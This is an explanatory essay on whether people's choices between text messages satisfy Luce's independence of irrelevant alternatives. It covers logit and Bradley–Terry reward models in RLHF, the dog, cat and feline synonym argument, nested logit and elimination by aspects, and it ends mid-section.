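# Whether human preferences over text messages satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives

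## What independence of irrelevant alternatives says about choices between messages

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a condition on how choices change when the list of options changes. In the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 version, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same regardless of what other options are available. Many statistical models of choice include this condition, including those used to teach chatbots what sort of answer people like.

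Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that human choices between text messages violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because almost any message has others that say virtually the same thing. In their example, the options for guessing someone's favourite pet are "dog", "cat" and "feline". To assess this argument, we need to state the condition exactly and distinguish it from two others with the same name.

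### Menus, choice probabilities and odds

A message here means a complete piece of text that someone can pick as a single option, such as a chatbot's answer or one of the replies a phone suggests under an incoming text. A menu is the set of messages a person chooses from. The choice probability of a message is the share of people who pick it from a given menu or, if one person chooses repeatedly, the share of occasions on which they pick it. The odds of one message against another are the ratio of their choice probabilities. Within one menu, the odds are a ratio of counts, as in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020).

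Suppose a chatbot could answer the question "What should I cook tonight?" by recommending soup, roast chicken or pizza. Six hundred people choose between the soup and chicken answers, and another six hundred choose among all three. The counts below are invented, and the second and third rows show two possible results of the three-way choice.

| Menu | Soup | Chicken | Pizza | Odds of soup over chicken |
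|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, chicken | 400 | 200 | not on the menu | 2.0 |
| Soup, chicken, pizza (first outcome) | 240 | 120 | 240 | 2.0 |
| Soup, chicken, pizza (second outcome) | 210 | 150 | 240 | 1.4 |

The first outcome agrees with IIA and the second does not, even though pizza is equally popular in both. Under IIA, a new message can take any share of the choices, as long as it takes the same proportion of choosers from each existing message. In the first outcome, soup and chicken each lose 40% of their choosers, so the odds between them stay the same. In the second, soup loses nearly half and chicken loses a quarter, so the odds change.

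Write P(x, M) for the probability that a chooser picks message x from menu M. Luce's condition is then that, for any two messages x and y and any two menus M and M′ that both contain them,

P(x, M) / P(y, M) = P(x, M′) / P(y, M′).

The condition doesn't apply to a menu from which nobody picks either x or y, because the odds between them are then undefined.

Luce also stated the condition in terms of two-stage choice, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent. The probability of choosing x from a large menu must equal the probability of choosing any item in a smaller menu within it, times the probability of choosing x when only the smaller menu is available. In the first outcome, 360 of 600 people choose soup or chicken, which is 0.6, and two thirds of the people who see only those two choose soup. The product is 0.4, which matches the 240 of 600 people who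 choose soup from the full menu. In the second outcome, the calculation also predicts 0.4, but the observed share is 0.35.

### The logit model and its relatives

The logit model gives each message x a fixed score s(x) and makes its choice probability proportional to the exponential of that score. That it satisfies IIA takes three lines, where Z(M) stands for the sum of exp(s(z)) over every message z in the menu:

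1. P(x, M) = exp(s(x)) / Z(M), and P(y, M) = exp(s(y)) / Z(M).
2. Dividing the first by the second cancels Z(M) and leaves exp(s(x)) / exp(s(y)).
3. This equals exp(s(x) − s(y)), in which the menu does not appear.

The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) are therefore the difference between the two messages' scores. The same cancellation appears in the manual for Stata, a statistics program, which attributes independence of irrelevant alternatives to the model's functional form. The property doesn't depend on what the options are, so the model has it whether or not people's choices do.

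IIA also implies the logit model if the choice probabilities in every possible menu are nonzero and satisfy IIA. For any reference message r, let s(x) be the log-odds of choosing x over r when only those two are on offer. By IIA, the odds of x over r are exp(s(x)) in every menu that contains both, so the choice probabilities in any menu with r are proportional to exp(s). Removing r doesn't change the odds among the remaining messages, so the logit form holds in menus without r too. This is Luce's theorem, and it is why Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, can treat IIA as a complete characterization of the model. They also say that few practitioners deliberate over the assumption, and that people use the model because it is easy to fit, predict with and interpret.

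The shares depend only on differences between scores, so one score can be set to zero. If chicken's score is zero, soup and pizza each score ln 2, about 0.69, in the first outcome in the table. The exponentials of the scores for soup, chicken and pizza are then 2, 1 and 2, so their shares are two fifths, one fifth and two fifths.

The formula can also be derived from a model of a population, which Xu and colleagues illustrate with dinner recipes. Each recipe has a base score shared by everyone. Each person adds a private random amount to each recipe's score and chooses the recipe with the highest total. If the private amounts are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the population's choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit model. Independence is a strong assumption because it means that knowing someone likes one recipe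 more than most people do doesn't help predict how much that person likes any other.

With only two messages on the menu, the logit model goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x, {x, y}) = exp(s(x)) / (exp(s(x)) + exp(s(y))).

A score advantage of ln 2 means winning two comparisons in three, and equal scores mean an even split. When every menu has only two messages, no two different menus contain the same pair, so the odds between two messages can't be compared across menus. Luce's axiom is therefore vacuous for choices between two options, as *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) notes. Pairwise data can still contradict the Bradley–Terry model, which implies the product rule: the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. But data consisting only of pairs cannot show directly whether adding a third message shifts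 the odds between the first two.

The usual extension to rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of logit choices. The top message is chosen from the whole menu, the second from what remains, and so on. With exponentials of 2, 1 and 2 for soup, chicken and pizza, the probability of the ranking soup, pizza, chicken is 2/5 times 2/3, or 4/15, and that of soup, chicken, pizza is 2/5 times 1/3, or 2/15. The second step relies on IIA, since the model assumes that pizza is twice as likely as chicken to be chosen whether or not soup is still on the menu.

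### Three conditions with one name

The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 condition applies to voting rules that combine all the voters' rankings of the candidates into a single collective ranking. It requires the collective order of any two candidates to depend only on how the voters rank those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with two sets of ballots. In the first, three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. In the second, the same voters submit BAC, CAB and BCA. Each voter ranks A and C the same way both times, so a rule that meets the condition must put A and C in the same collective order both times.

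Majority voting between A and C satisfies this condition. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, violates it, because A and C tie on three points each with the first ballots, while C beats A by three points to two with the second. All three candidates appear on both sets of ballots, and only the voters' views of B change.

Arrow contributed to the confusion that followed by motivating the condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the poll, which seems to describe removing an option while preferences stay the same. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken one condition for another, but Bordes and Tideman later argued that he had not.

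The second condition concerns one person's choices when a menu shrinks. If someone picks an option from a menu, removing options they did not pick should not change their choice. The teaching page *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* retells a joke in which the comedian Groucho Marx violates this condition. Offered steak, fish or chicken, Groucho orders steak. The waiter comes back to say that there is no fish, and Groucho says that in that case he will have the chicken.

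The condition has sensible exceptions, though philosophers and economists often treat it as a minimum requirement of rationality. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a polite dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. The orange changes the guest's choice without being chosen, because the apple is then no longer the last piece of fruit.

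The third condition, Luce's, concerns probabilities. In 1973 the economist Paramesh Ray wrote that it "falls in a different category altogether" from Arrow's. It is more closely related to the second condition. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that choice probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom exactly when two requirements are met. First, the set of options with a non-zero chance of being picked must behave like the choices of someone who consistently picks the best available. Second, the split among those options must follow the ordinary rules of conditional probability as the menu shrinks. If a person always makes the same choice from the same menu, there is no split, so only the first requirement matters. In a large population, nearly every message is chosen by someone, so the first requirement is trivially met and the axiom holds or fails depending on the share of people who choose each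 message.

That theorem applies to one set of choice probabilities at a time. Pooling the choices of consistent people can produce shares that violate Luce's condition, even with just two people. Suppose Ann likes the pizza answer best, then soup, then chicken, while Ben likes chicken best, then soup, then pizza. Each always picks their highest-ranked message on the menu, so neither can ever do what Groucho did. When offered only soup and chicken, Ann picks soup and Ben picks chicken, so the odds of soup over chicken are one to one. When pizza is added, Ann switches to pizza and Ben stays with chicken, so those odds drop to zero.

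The zero arises only because the example has just two people. If we add Carol, who likes soup best, the odds of soup to chicken are two to one without pizza and one to one with it. This still violates IIA because pizza attracts only people who would otherwise have chosen soup, whereas IIA requires it to draw from soup and chicken in proportion to how many people chose each.

The teaching page gives a real example of this. During the 2008 American presidential primaries, pollsters asked people to choose among John McCain, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Most of Clinton's supporters preferred Obama to McCain, so a poll with all three names understated how Obama would do against McCain alone. This could happen even if all of those voters were rational. In terms of the population story above, private liking for Clinton went together with private liking for Obama, but in the logit model, the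 two are unrelated.

A person can also reverse their choices while satisfying Luce's condition. Suppose one person chooses randomly according to the logit model, with exponentials of 2, 1 and 2 as before. If this person sees the full menu and then soup and chicken alone, with independent draws, they will pick soup and then chicken, or chicken and then soup, with a combined probability of 4/15. Both are Groucho reversals. So neither one person's inconsistency nor everyone's consistency shows whether IIA holds in Luce's sense.

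Xu and colleagues adopt Luce's version, and it is the one at issue for choices between messages. From here on IIA means Luce's condition.

### How people's choices become preference data

Most large collections of choices between messages exist because developers use them to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Xu and colleagues describe the standard procedure. A language model already trained to imitate a large amount of text produces two responses to a prompt, and an annotator, either a person or an AI model standing in for one, picks the better response. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores any response, and then adjust the language model towards responses that score highly.

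Each item of preference data consists of a menu and the choice someone made from it. The most common menu is a pair of messages. Some projects ask annotators to pick one response from a longer list, and customer-service agents do the same when they send one of several suggested replies. An agent who writes a new reply instead has chosen something that was not on the menu. Other projects ask annotators to rank the whole menu. A ranking of four messages gives six pairwise comparisons or, under the Plackett–Luce model, three successive choices.

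The reward model is usually a neural network that computes a score from the text itself, so it can also score messages no annotator has seen. Developers train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the logit formula. When each choice is between two messages, this amounts to fitting a Bradley–Terry model, and longer menus add more terms to the formula's sum.

The logit form then makes the scores satisfy IIA even if people's choices did not. Suppose developers fit one score per message to the first and third rows of the table together, where the odds of soup over chicken were 2.0 without pizza and 1.4 with it. The best-fitting scores put the odds at about 1.74 for both menus, which matches neither group's choices.

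## The dog, cat and feline argument

Xu and colleagues argue from a menu of one-word messages, each a guess at someone's favourite pet. At first the menu has only "dog" and "cat", and half the people pick each word. Then "feline" is added. Since it names the same animal as "cat", one would expect those who pick it to be people who would otherwise have picked "cat", but IIA requires that some of them would otherwise have picked "dog".

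### Two predictions for the longer menu

In the logit model, an even split between "dog" and "cat" means that the two words have equal scores. Xu and colleagues give "feline" the same score, so each of the three words gets a third of the choices. The share for "dog" falls from a half to a third, so the model implies that a third of the people who choose "dog" over "cat" would choose "feline" if it were also offered. Xu and colleagues say that this "of course makes no sense".

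Their alternative, which they call a dichotomy model, has two types of people and two categories of message. A message is worth 1 to a person if it is in their favoured category and 0 otherwise. Each person picks the most valuable message on the menu, breaking ties at random with equal probability. Suppose a share p of the population belongs to one type, and the menu has k messages from that type's favoured category and at least one from the other. Each of those k messages is then chosen with probability p/k.

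In the pet example, half the population are dog lovers and half are cat lovers. "Dog" is the only word for dog, so it is chosen with probability 1/2 from any menu that also has a word for cat. "Cat" is chosen with probability 1/2 when it is the only word for cat on the menu, and 1/4 when "feline" is also there, because cat lovers split evenly between the two words.

| Menu | Model | Dog | Cat | Feline | Odds of dog over cat |
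|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | Either model | 1/2 | 1/2 | not on the menu | 1 |
| Dog, feline | Either model | 1/2 | not on the menu | 1/2 | no comparison |
| Dog, cat, feline | Logit, equal scores | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Dog, cat, feline | Two groups | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 |

In the two-group model, adding "feline" changes the odds of "dog" over "cat" from 1:1 to 2:1, so IIA fails. This is full substitution, in which the duplicate takes share only from the message it duplicates. The logit model instead produces dilution, in which the duplicate takes share from every option in proportion.

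Changing the scores wouldn't let the logit model match both menus. To get shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 from the longer menu, "dog" must score ln 2 above each of the other two words. The model then predicts that people choose "dog" twice as often as "cat" when only those two are available, but the people in the example split evenly. The gap between the two models' predictions also grows as synonyms are added. With nine words for cat on the menu, "dog" gets a tenth of the choices in the equal-score logit model and half in the two-group model.

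As with Ann, Ben and Carol, each person in the two-group population satisfies IIA, and only the pooled shares violate it. So "human preferences" here means the preferences of a population, or of one person whose tastes vary from one occasion to the next. Daniel McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that these two cases are formally equivalent, because a person who draws new tastes before each choice produces the same probabilities as a random draw of people with fixed tastes.

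### The premises

The argument has three premises:

- **Equivalence:** every chooser is indifferent between "cat" and "feline".
- **Divided tastes:** some people prefer "dog" to both words for cat, and some prefer either word for cat to "dog".
- **Unchanged share:** adding "feline" to a menu of "dog" and "cat" leaves the share of "dog" where it was.

Equivalence depends on how much the chooser values each message, which a dictionary can't establish. Two messages can therefore be equivalent without meaning the same thing. Xu and colleagues also apply their model to political commentary, in a hypothetical world where conservatives like all conservative commentary equally and liberals like all liberal commentary equally. Two liberal columns could then be equivalent even if they share no sentences.

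*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) makes the same point about buses of different colours. If a traveller cares about colour, the buses aren't duplicates, even if they are otherwise alike. The paper therefore defines duplicates by behaviour. Two options are duplicates if replacing one with the other, on any menu, doesn't change the choice probabilities of the remaining options. "Cat" and "feline" look like duplicates by this test, since "dog" gets half the choices against either.

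But the equal-score logit model also gives "dog" half the choices against either word, and in that model adding "feline" still cuts the share of "dog" to a third. So data showing that people treat two wordings as interchangeable would not be enough to show that the share of "dog" stays at half when both are on the menu. Gul and colleagues therefore need a further assumption, which they call elimination of duplicates. Under this assumption, adding a duplicate of an option already on the menu doesn't change the choice probabilities of options that have no overlap with it.

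In the pet example, if people have fixed tastes and always pick a message they like best, the other premises imply that the share picking "dog" stays the same when "feline" is added. Dog lovers still like "dog" best, and cat lovers have no new reason to pick it. This doesn't follow in the logit model because its random amounts are independent across words. Someone who likes "dog" more than "cat" may still like "feline" more than "dog", which can't happen if that person is indifferent between "cat" and "feline".

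The argument works only if people care which animal the message names and disagree about it, which the example takes for granted. If everyone agrees, IIA can hold. Suppose everyone asked "What is two plus two?" picks "4" from a menu of "4" and "5". Adding "four" splits those people between two correct answers, but still nobody picks "5", so the odds between "4" and "5" don't change. IIA also holds if people are indifferent among all three pet words and pick at random, since each word's share is then 1/2 on the short menus and 1/3 on the long one.

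### Why the tie-breaking rule doesn't matter

The figures of 1/4 for "cat" and "feline" depend on cat lovers choosing evenly between the two words. Real people might not do that, but IIA fails even if the split is uneven. Let d be the share of people who prefer "dog", where 0 < d < 1.

1. When the menu is "dog" and "cat", "dog" gets d and "cat" gets 1 − d.
2. When the menu is "dog" and "feline", "dog" again gets d, and "feline" gets 1 − d. The cat lovers have only one word to choose from in each case, so there is no tie to break.
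3. When all three words are on the menu, "dog" still gets d. To keep its odds against "dog", "cat" must still get 1 − d, and for the same reason "feline" must get 1 − d.
4. That adds up to 2(1 − d) for the two words, but there is only 1 − d left for them to share. The two amounts are equal only if d is 1, which would mean that there are no cat lovers.

At least one of the two words must therefore change its odds against "dog". The tie-breaking rule determines only which word does so and by how much, as these examples with equal numbers of dog lovers and cat lovers show:

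| Cat lovers' choices from the full menu | Dog | Cat | Feline | Odds of dog over cat | Odds of dog over feline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half pick each word | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Four in five pick "cat" | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.25 | 5 |
| All pick "cat" | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 | infinite |

Both odds are 1 on the menus of two. In the bottom row, the odds between "dog" and "cat" are still 1, but nobody chooses "feline", which split evenly with "dog" on a menu of two. IIA therefore fails, though someone who checked only "dog" and "cat" would conclude that it holds.

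### Debreu's recordings and the two buses

The argument is almost as old as Luce's axiom. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in 1960, in a review of Luce's book *Individual Choice Behavior* for the *American Economic Review*. His example, described in *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024), involved the Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony with a different conductor. Someone torn between Debussy and Beethoven has little reason to favour Beethoven more because a second conductor is available.

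Most people now know the objection as the red-bus/blue-bus example. A traveller can go by car or by blue bus, and then a red bus is added that differs from the blue one only in colour. In Blavatskyy's version, the probability of choosing the car stays the same and the probability of choosing the blue bus halves. If the traveller was equally likely to take either at first, the probabilities become 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus, as in the two-group model of pets.

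McFadden gets these numbers from a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim, and explains them by tastes that apply to several options at once, such as a liking for animals or for machines. Such a taste counts equally for or against both bicycles, so anyone who definitely prefers the pony to the first bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the second. Smaller differences between the bicycles, such as colour, matter mostly when choosing between them. McFadden credits Debreu with the general point that Luce's model gives too large a combined share to options that people see as similar. For the pet words, the combined share of "cat" and "feline" is 2/3 in the equal-score logit model and 1/2 in the two-group model.

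The problem extends beyond the logit formula to every model in which choice probabilities depend only on one fixed score per option and a higher score always helps. McFadden cites a 1972 result by the psychologist Amos Tversky, which implies that in such models, if "dog" gets a larger share than "cat" from the full menu, "feline" must do better against "cat" than against "dog". In the two-group model, "dog" gets the larger share, 1/2 against 1/4, yet "feline" gets exactly half the choices in either pairing. (Dog lovers who see only "cat" and "feline" value both at 0 and pick at random.) So replacing the Gumbel distribution with, say, independent normal distributions of equal spread wouldn't fix the problem. The model would need some way to represent that "cat" and "feline" are alike.

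Duplicates can also change which option is chosen most often. Gul and colleagues imagine a train and three buses of different colours, where each bus gets 60% of the choices when the train is the only alternative. With all three buses on the menu, a person who ignores colour picks each bus 20% of the time and the train 40% of the time. Choice frequencies therefore suggest that every bus is preferable to the train in the pairwise choices but less preferable on the full menu. Under IIA, each bus would keep its 3:2 odds against the train, and the train's share would be 2/11, or about 18%.

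The argument therefore has the same form as Debreu's, but the claim about text is new. People can reword most messages with very little effort, whereas a city has a limited number of buses that differ only in colour.

### What the argument establishes without data

Xu and colleagues state as fact that "Human preferences for text messages do not satisfy IIA," but at this point in their paper they have reported no human choices. They write that adding "feline" "ought not" to reduce the probability that an individual prefers dogs, and that it "should not" reduce the probability that an individual chooses "dog". The first claim is about taste in pets, which doesn't depend on the words offered. The second is about what people pick, which is what IIA concerns, and people may click carelessly or read only the first two options. The two-group model isn't evidence of how people choose, because Xu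 and colleagues built it to make the failure easy to see, and the values 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 come from its assumptions.

This is the most serious weakness in the argument, since it leaves the conclusion as a prediction, though a good one. If "dog" splits evenly with "cat" and also with "feline", IIA holds only if "dog" gets exactly a third of the choices from the full menu. The argument doesn't need the share of "dog" to stay at a half, because any share between a third and a half would also violate IIA. A defender of IIA has to believe that a third of the people who prefer "dog" to "cat" will switch to "feline" when it is added to the menu, and it is hard to think of a reason why they would. Gul and colleagues also say that research on choice in general has found systematic violations of Luce's model, and that Debreu's example anticipated the best known of them. Those findings make a violation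 more likely for text as well, but they don't show how large it would be.

Seeing two words for cat could affect people's choices. It might draw some undecided people away from "dog" by making them think of cats, or it might make "dog" stand out as the odd one. Either effect would contradict the premise that the share choosing "dog" stays the same. But IIA would still fail unless that share happened to fall to exactly a third, so the objection weakens the premise much more than the conclusion.

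### Is "feline" really equivalent to "cat"?

"Feline" is more formal than "cat", and few people would use it to name their favourite pet. If four in five cat lovers prefer "cat", the shares from the full menu are 50% for "dog", 40% for "cat" and 10% for "feline". These shares match those from lopsided tie-breaking and violate IIA in the same way, provided that cat lovers still pick "feline" when the only other option is "dog". Most presumably would, since "dog" names the wrong animal.

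Some dog lovers might also like the odd word "feline". Suppose one person in twenty finds it funny and picks it from any menu, whatever their favourite animal. "Dog" and "cat" then get 47.5% each from the full menu, and the odds between them stay at 1:1. But "feline" gets 52.5% when the only other option is "dog" and 5% when "cat" is also available, so IIA fails for "dog" and "feline".

The objection succeeds if people care more about the wording than about the animal. If every cat lover disliked "feline" so much that they would rather answer "dog", nobody would pick "feline" from either menu that includes "dog", so adding it would change nothing. This is unlikely for a guess about pets but more plausible for a joke or a condolence message, where a clumsy version may be worse than a well-written message that says something else. The difference in register therefore limits the argument to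 messages whose content matters more to people than their phrasing. For those messages, a closer pair of wordings, such as "cat" and "a cat", would make the same point and be harder to dispute.

### From one pair of synonyms to text in general

IIA is a claim about every menu, so a single menu where it fails refutes it. If people choose among "dog", "cat" and "feline" as Xu and colleagues expect, then human preferences over text violate IIA, even if no other messages in the language have synonyms.

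But the failure would matter little if it occurred only with pet names. To show that it is widespread, Xu and colleagues claim that, for any message, others can be "virtually equivalent". They don't defend this claim at length, but they later observe that the number of ways to express something grows quickly with the length of text it requires, so an idea that takes a thousand words has many more roughly equivalent versions than one that takes ten. This is convincing for explanations and advice, which make up much of what chatbots write. It is less convincing for poems, which Xu and colleagues mention as messages people might compare, because paraphrasing a poem usually makes it worse. Exact quotations have a similar problem, since they can't be reworded and remain exact.

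The argument still works if "cat" and "feline" are only close to equivalent. Suppose that "feline" is slightly less popular than "cat", so that "dog" ties with "cat" but beats "feline" by 55 to 45. IIA then predicts that "dog" will get about 35% of choices when all three are offered. If everyone who prefers "dog" to "cat" still chooses "dog", and everyone else chooses "cat" or "feline", then "dog" gets 50%, which is about 15 percentage points more than IIA predicts.

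However, the argument works only if the menu includes two near-synonyms and a message that says something different, and if people disagree about which content they prefer. Choices can split evenly among three paraphrases of one answer, or between two correct answers when the third is wrong and nobody picks it, without violating IIA. The argument therefore applies most clearly to questions of taste or opinion, on menus of three or more messages. A defender of IIA could reply that "cat" and "feline" are a single option, which would shift the dispute to how to count messages.

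## How tastes and noise decide how much an equivalent message changes the odds

Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" can leave the share of "dog" at a half, reduce it to a third, or put it somewhere in between. The result depends on how much of the variation in choices comes from feelings about the animals and how much from tastes or errors specific to each word. Wanting a cat favours both "cat" and "feline", but liking the sound of "feline", or clicking it by mistake, favours only "feline".

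### The pair shift and the pooled shift

Let A be a message, B a message that says something else, and B′ a duplicate of B. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, use two measures of the effect of adding B′ to a menu of A and B. Both start from the log-odds of A over B when the menu has only those two messages.

- **Pair shift:** the log-odds of A over B on the menu of three, minus the starting value.
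- **Pooled shift:** the log-odds of A over B and B′ together, ln[P(A) / (P(B) + P(B′))], on the menu of three, minus the starting value.

IIA requires the pair shift to be zero. The pooled shift shows whether the odds of choosing A over its rival fall when the rival's two versions are counted together.

Suppose B and B′ are equally popular. Under dilution, the odds of "dog" over "cat" are 1 on both menus, so the pair shift is 0. The odds of "dog" over both cat words together fall from 1 to 1/2, so the pooled shift is −ln 2, or about −0.69. Under full substitution, the odds of "dog" over "cat" double, so the pair shift is +ln 2. The odds of "dog" over both cat words together stay at 1, so the pooled shift is 0.

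If the two versions aren't equally popular, the pooled shift is lower than the pair shift by ln(1 + P(B′)/P(B)) instead of ln 2. For example, when four in five cat lovers pick "cat", the shares are 50% for "dog", 40% for "cat" and 10% for the other cat message. The pair shift is only 0.22, although "dog" has lost nothing and the pooled shift is still 0. The pair shift depends on how B's supporters divided as well as how much A lost, which is all the pooled shift measures.

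### Separate draws and shared draws

The logit model adds separately drawn noise to each message's score. When the two words for cat and the word "dog" have equal scores, each is equally likely to get the highest total, so a word for cat has the highest total two-thirds of the time.

With Gumbel noise, this advantage is exactly ln 2, because the higher of two independent standard Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw plus ln 2. One of two equally good wordings is therefore chosen over "dog" as often as a single message with a score ln 2 higher would be, which is why the pooled shift is −ln 2.

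Now suppose that "feline" always gets the same random amount as "cat". The higher of two identical numbers is just that number, so anyone whose total for "dog" beats "cat" also has a total for "dog" that beats "feline". "Dog" keeps its half and the extra chance disappears. (Noise common to all three words makes no difference, because it doesn't affect which total is highest.)

Stata's manual says that the plausibility of IIA depends on whether the errors are independent across options, but independence alone doesn't guarantee IIA. Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that if every option's error is drawn independently from the same distribution, and menus of three are included, only the Gumbel distribution makes the model equivalent to Luce's axiom. With normal noise and unequal scores, the odds would change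 slightly from menu to menu. If all three scores are equal, any continuous distribution gives each option a one-third chance of being chosen, by symmetry.

Yellott also compares choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk with choosing one from k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that coffee's total share should be the same in both cases. IIA implies this, since every drink gets the same boost of ln k, and full substitution implies it too. Their predictions differ only when some options have more duplicates than others, as when a menu has two words for cat and one for dog.

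### Nested logit: partly shared noise

The usual way to represent noise that is partly shared is the nested logit model. The modeller sorts the options into groups of similar ones, called nests. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, describe the model as two uses of Luce's rule, one to choose a nest and one to choose an option within it. For the pet words, "dog" has a nest to itself and the two cat words share one. If each word has a strength of 1, the calculation runs as follows:

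1. Add up the strengths of the words in each nest that are on the menu. This gives 1 for the dog nest and 2 for the cat nest.
2. Raise each sum to the power λ, a number between 0 and 1. The nests now have strengths of 1 and 2^λ.
3. Choose a nest in proportion to these strengths. The dog nest, and so the word "dog", gets 1/(1 + 2^λ).
4. Choose a word within the nest in proportion to the original strengths, so that "cat" and "feline" split the rest evenly.

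The odds of "dog" over "cat" are then 2^(1−λ), up from 1 on the menu of two. The pair shift is (1 − λ) ln 2 and the pooled shift is −λ ln 2.

| λ | Dog | Cat | Feline | Pair shift | Pooled shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary logit) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | 37.3% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 0.17 | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.25 | 45.7% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 0.52 | −0.17 |
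| Approaching 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.69 | 0 |

Economists usually treat 1 − λ as a measure of how similar the options in a nest are. The correlation between the noise in "cat" and "feline" is 1 − λ², so at λ = 0.5 it is 0.75. Even with that strong correlation, the probability of choosing "dog" falls about halfway from a half to a third. It stays close to a half only if "cat" and "feline" share nearly all of their noise.

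The share for "dog" can also fall below a third. Kovach and Tserenjigmid note that some researchers have estimated λ above 1, including in a study of product bundling, and they interpret such values as a sign that the options complement each other. With λ = 1.5, "dog" would fall to 26%. For text, a λ above 1 would mean that a second wording makes the shared content more attractive.

Nested logit violates IIA only when the new option is similar to exactly one of the two options being compared. For example, adding "goldfish" in a nest of its own doesn't change the odds of "dog" over "cat", and adding "dog" to a menu of "cat" and "feline" doesn't change the odds between those two. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that dropping IIA only when the new option is similar to exactly one of the two leads to a general version of the model, in which any rule can set the strength of a nest. Someone who accepts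 the dog, cat and feline argument can therefore keep IIA in all other cases.

Nested logit requires each message to belong to exactly one nest, which is a problem for text because an answer about dinner might share its recipe with one message and its tone with another. Cross-nested logit lets an option belong to several nests, but Kovach and Tserenjigmid show that without restrictions on its parameters, it can fit any set of choice probabilities, so a good fit would not be evidence of how people choose.

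### Elimination by aspects

*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) proposes a process that can also produce full substitution, but in which people don't compare totals. Each option is a set of aspects, which for a message might include its content, tone and wording. The chooser selects an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share have no effect on the choice, since they can't eliminate anything.

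Suppose that "dog" has a single aspect with a weight of 1. "Cat" and "feline" share the aspect of naming a cat, which has a weight of 0.8, and each also has a wording aspect of its own with a weight of 0.2. "Dog" and "cat" both have a total weight of 1, so they split evenly on a menu of two. On the menu of three, the weights add up to 2.2, and the choice can go as follows:

- With probability 1/2.2, or 45.5%, the chooser selects the dog aspect, which eliminates both words for cat.
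- With probability 0.8/2.2, or 36.4%, the chooser selects the aspect of naming a cat. This eliminates "dog", and the wording aspects then decide evenly between "cat" and "feline".
- With probability 0.2/2.2, or 9.1% for each wording, the chooser selects the wording of "cat" or "feline" straight away, and only that word survives.

"Dog" therefore gets 45.5% and each word for cat gets 27.3%. If the wording aspects have weight w and the shared aspect has weight 1 − w, the share of "dog" is 1/(2 + w). This is a third when the cat words share nothing (w = 1), and it approaches a half as w approaches 0. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) derives the same limit for Debreu's recordings. As the features that distinguish the two Beethoven albums lose their weight, the choice becomes one between Beethoven and Debussy, and the two albums split Beethoven's share.

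Elimination by aspects describes a very different mental process from adding noise to scores. Tversky, whom Kohli and Jedidi quote, thought that each sequence of aspects corresponds to a state of mind that leads to a single choice, and that choices vary because states of mind do. But the two approaches are mathematically close. Kohli and Jedidi derive elimination by aspects by adding independent Gumbel noise to each aspect instead of each option. Two messages that share an aspect then share its noise, and the ordinary logit model is the special case in which every option has one aspect that no other option has.

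Kohli and Jedidi (2017) later proved, in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, that nested logit is equivalent to a form of elimination by aspects in which the aspects form a tree. In the pet example, the two models agree when 2^λ = 1 + w, so the weights above correspond to a λ of about 0.26. We therefore can't tell from shares like these whether people eliminate options or weigh them up.

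Under elimination by aspects, a tiny advantage can decide the choice between near-equivalent messages while barely affecting the odds of choosing a different one. The slides *Heuristic Choice Models* use the example of a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and the trip to Paris plus a dollar. Each city has a weight of 1,000 and the dollar has a weight of 1. If all three are on offer, nobody chooses plain Paris, because it has nothing that Paris plus a dollar lacks. Rome is chosen with probability 1,000/2,001, just under half. Adding Paris plus a dollar therefore shifts the log odds of Rome over plain Paris infinitely (the pair shift), but shifts the log odds of Rome over either Paris trip by only about −0.001 (the pooled shift). Similarly, a slightly clearer version of an answer could take all of the original's share and leave a rival answer's share almost unchanged.

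### Groups whose members each satisfy IIA

The shared noise described so far could arise within a single person. It can also come from differences between people, even if each person treats "cat" and "feline" as entirely separate options.

Suppose half the population are dog lovers and half are cat lovers, and each person follows the logit model exactly. Words for a person's favourite animal have a score of 2 and words for the other animal have a score of 0. A dog lover sometimes picks a word for cat, unlike in the two-group model with fixed tastes. On a menu of "dog" and "cat", a dog lover picks "cat" with probability 1/(e² + 1), or about 12%.

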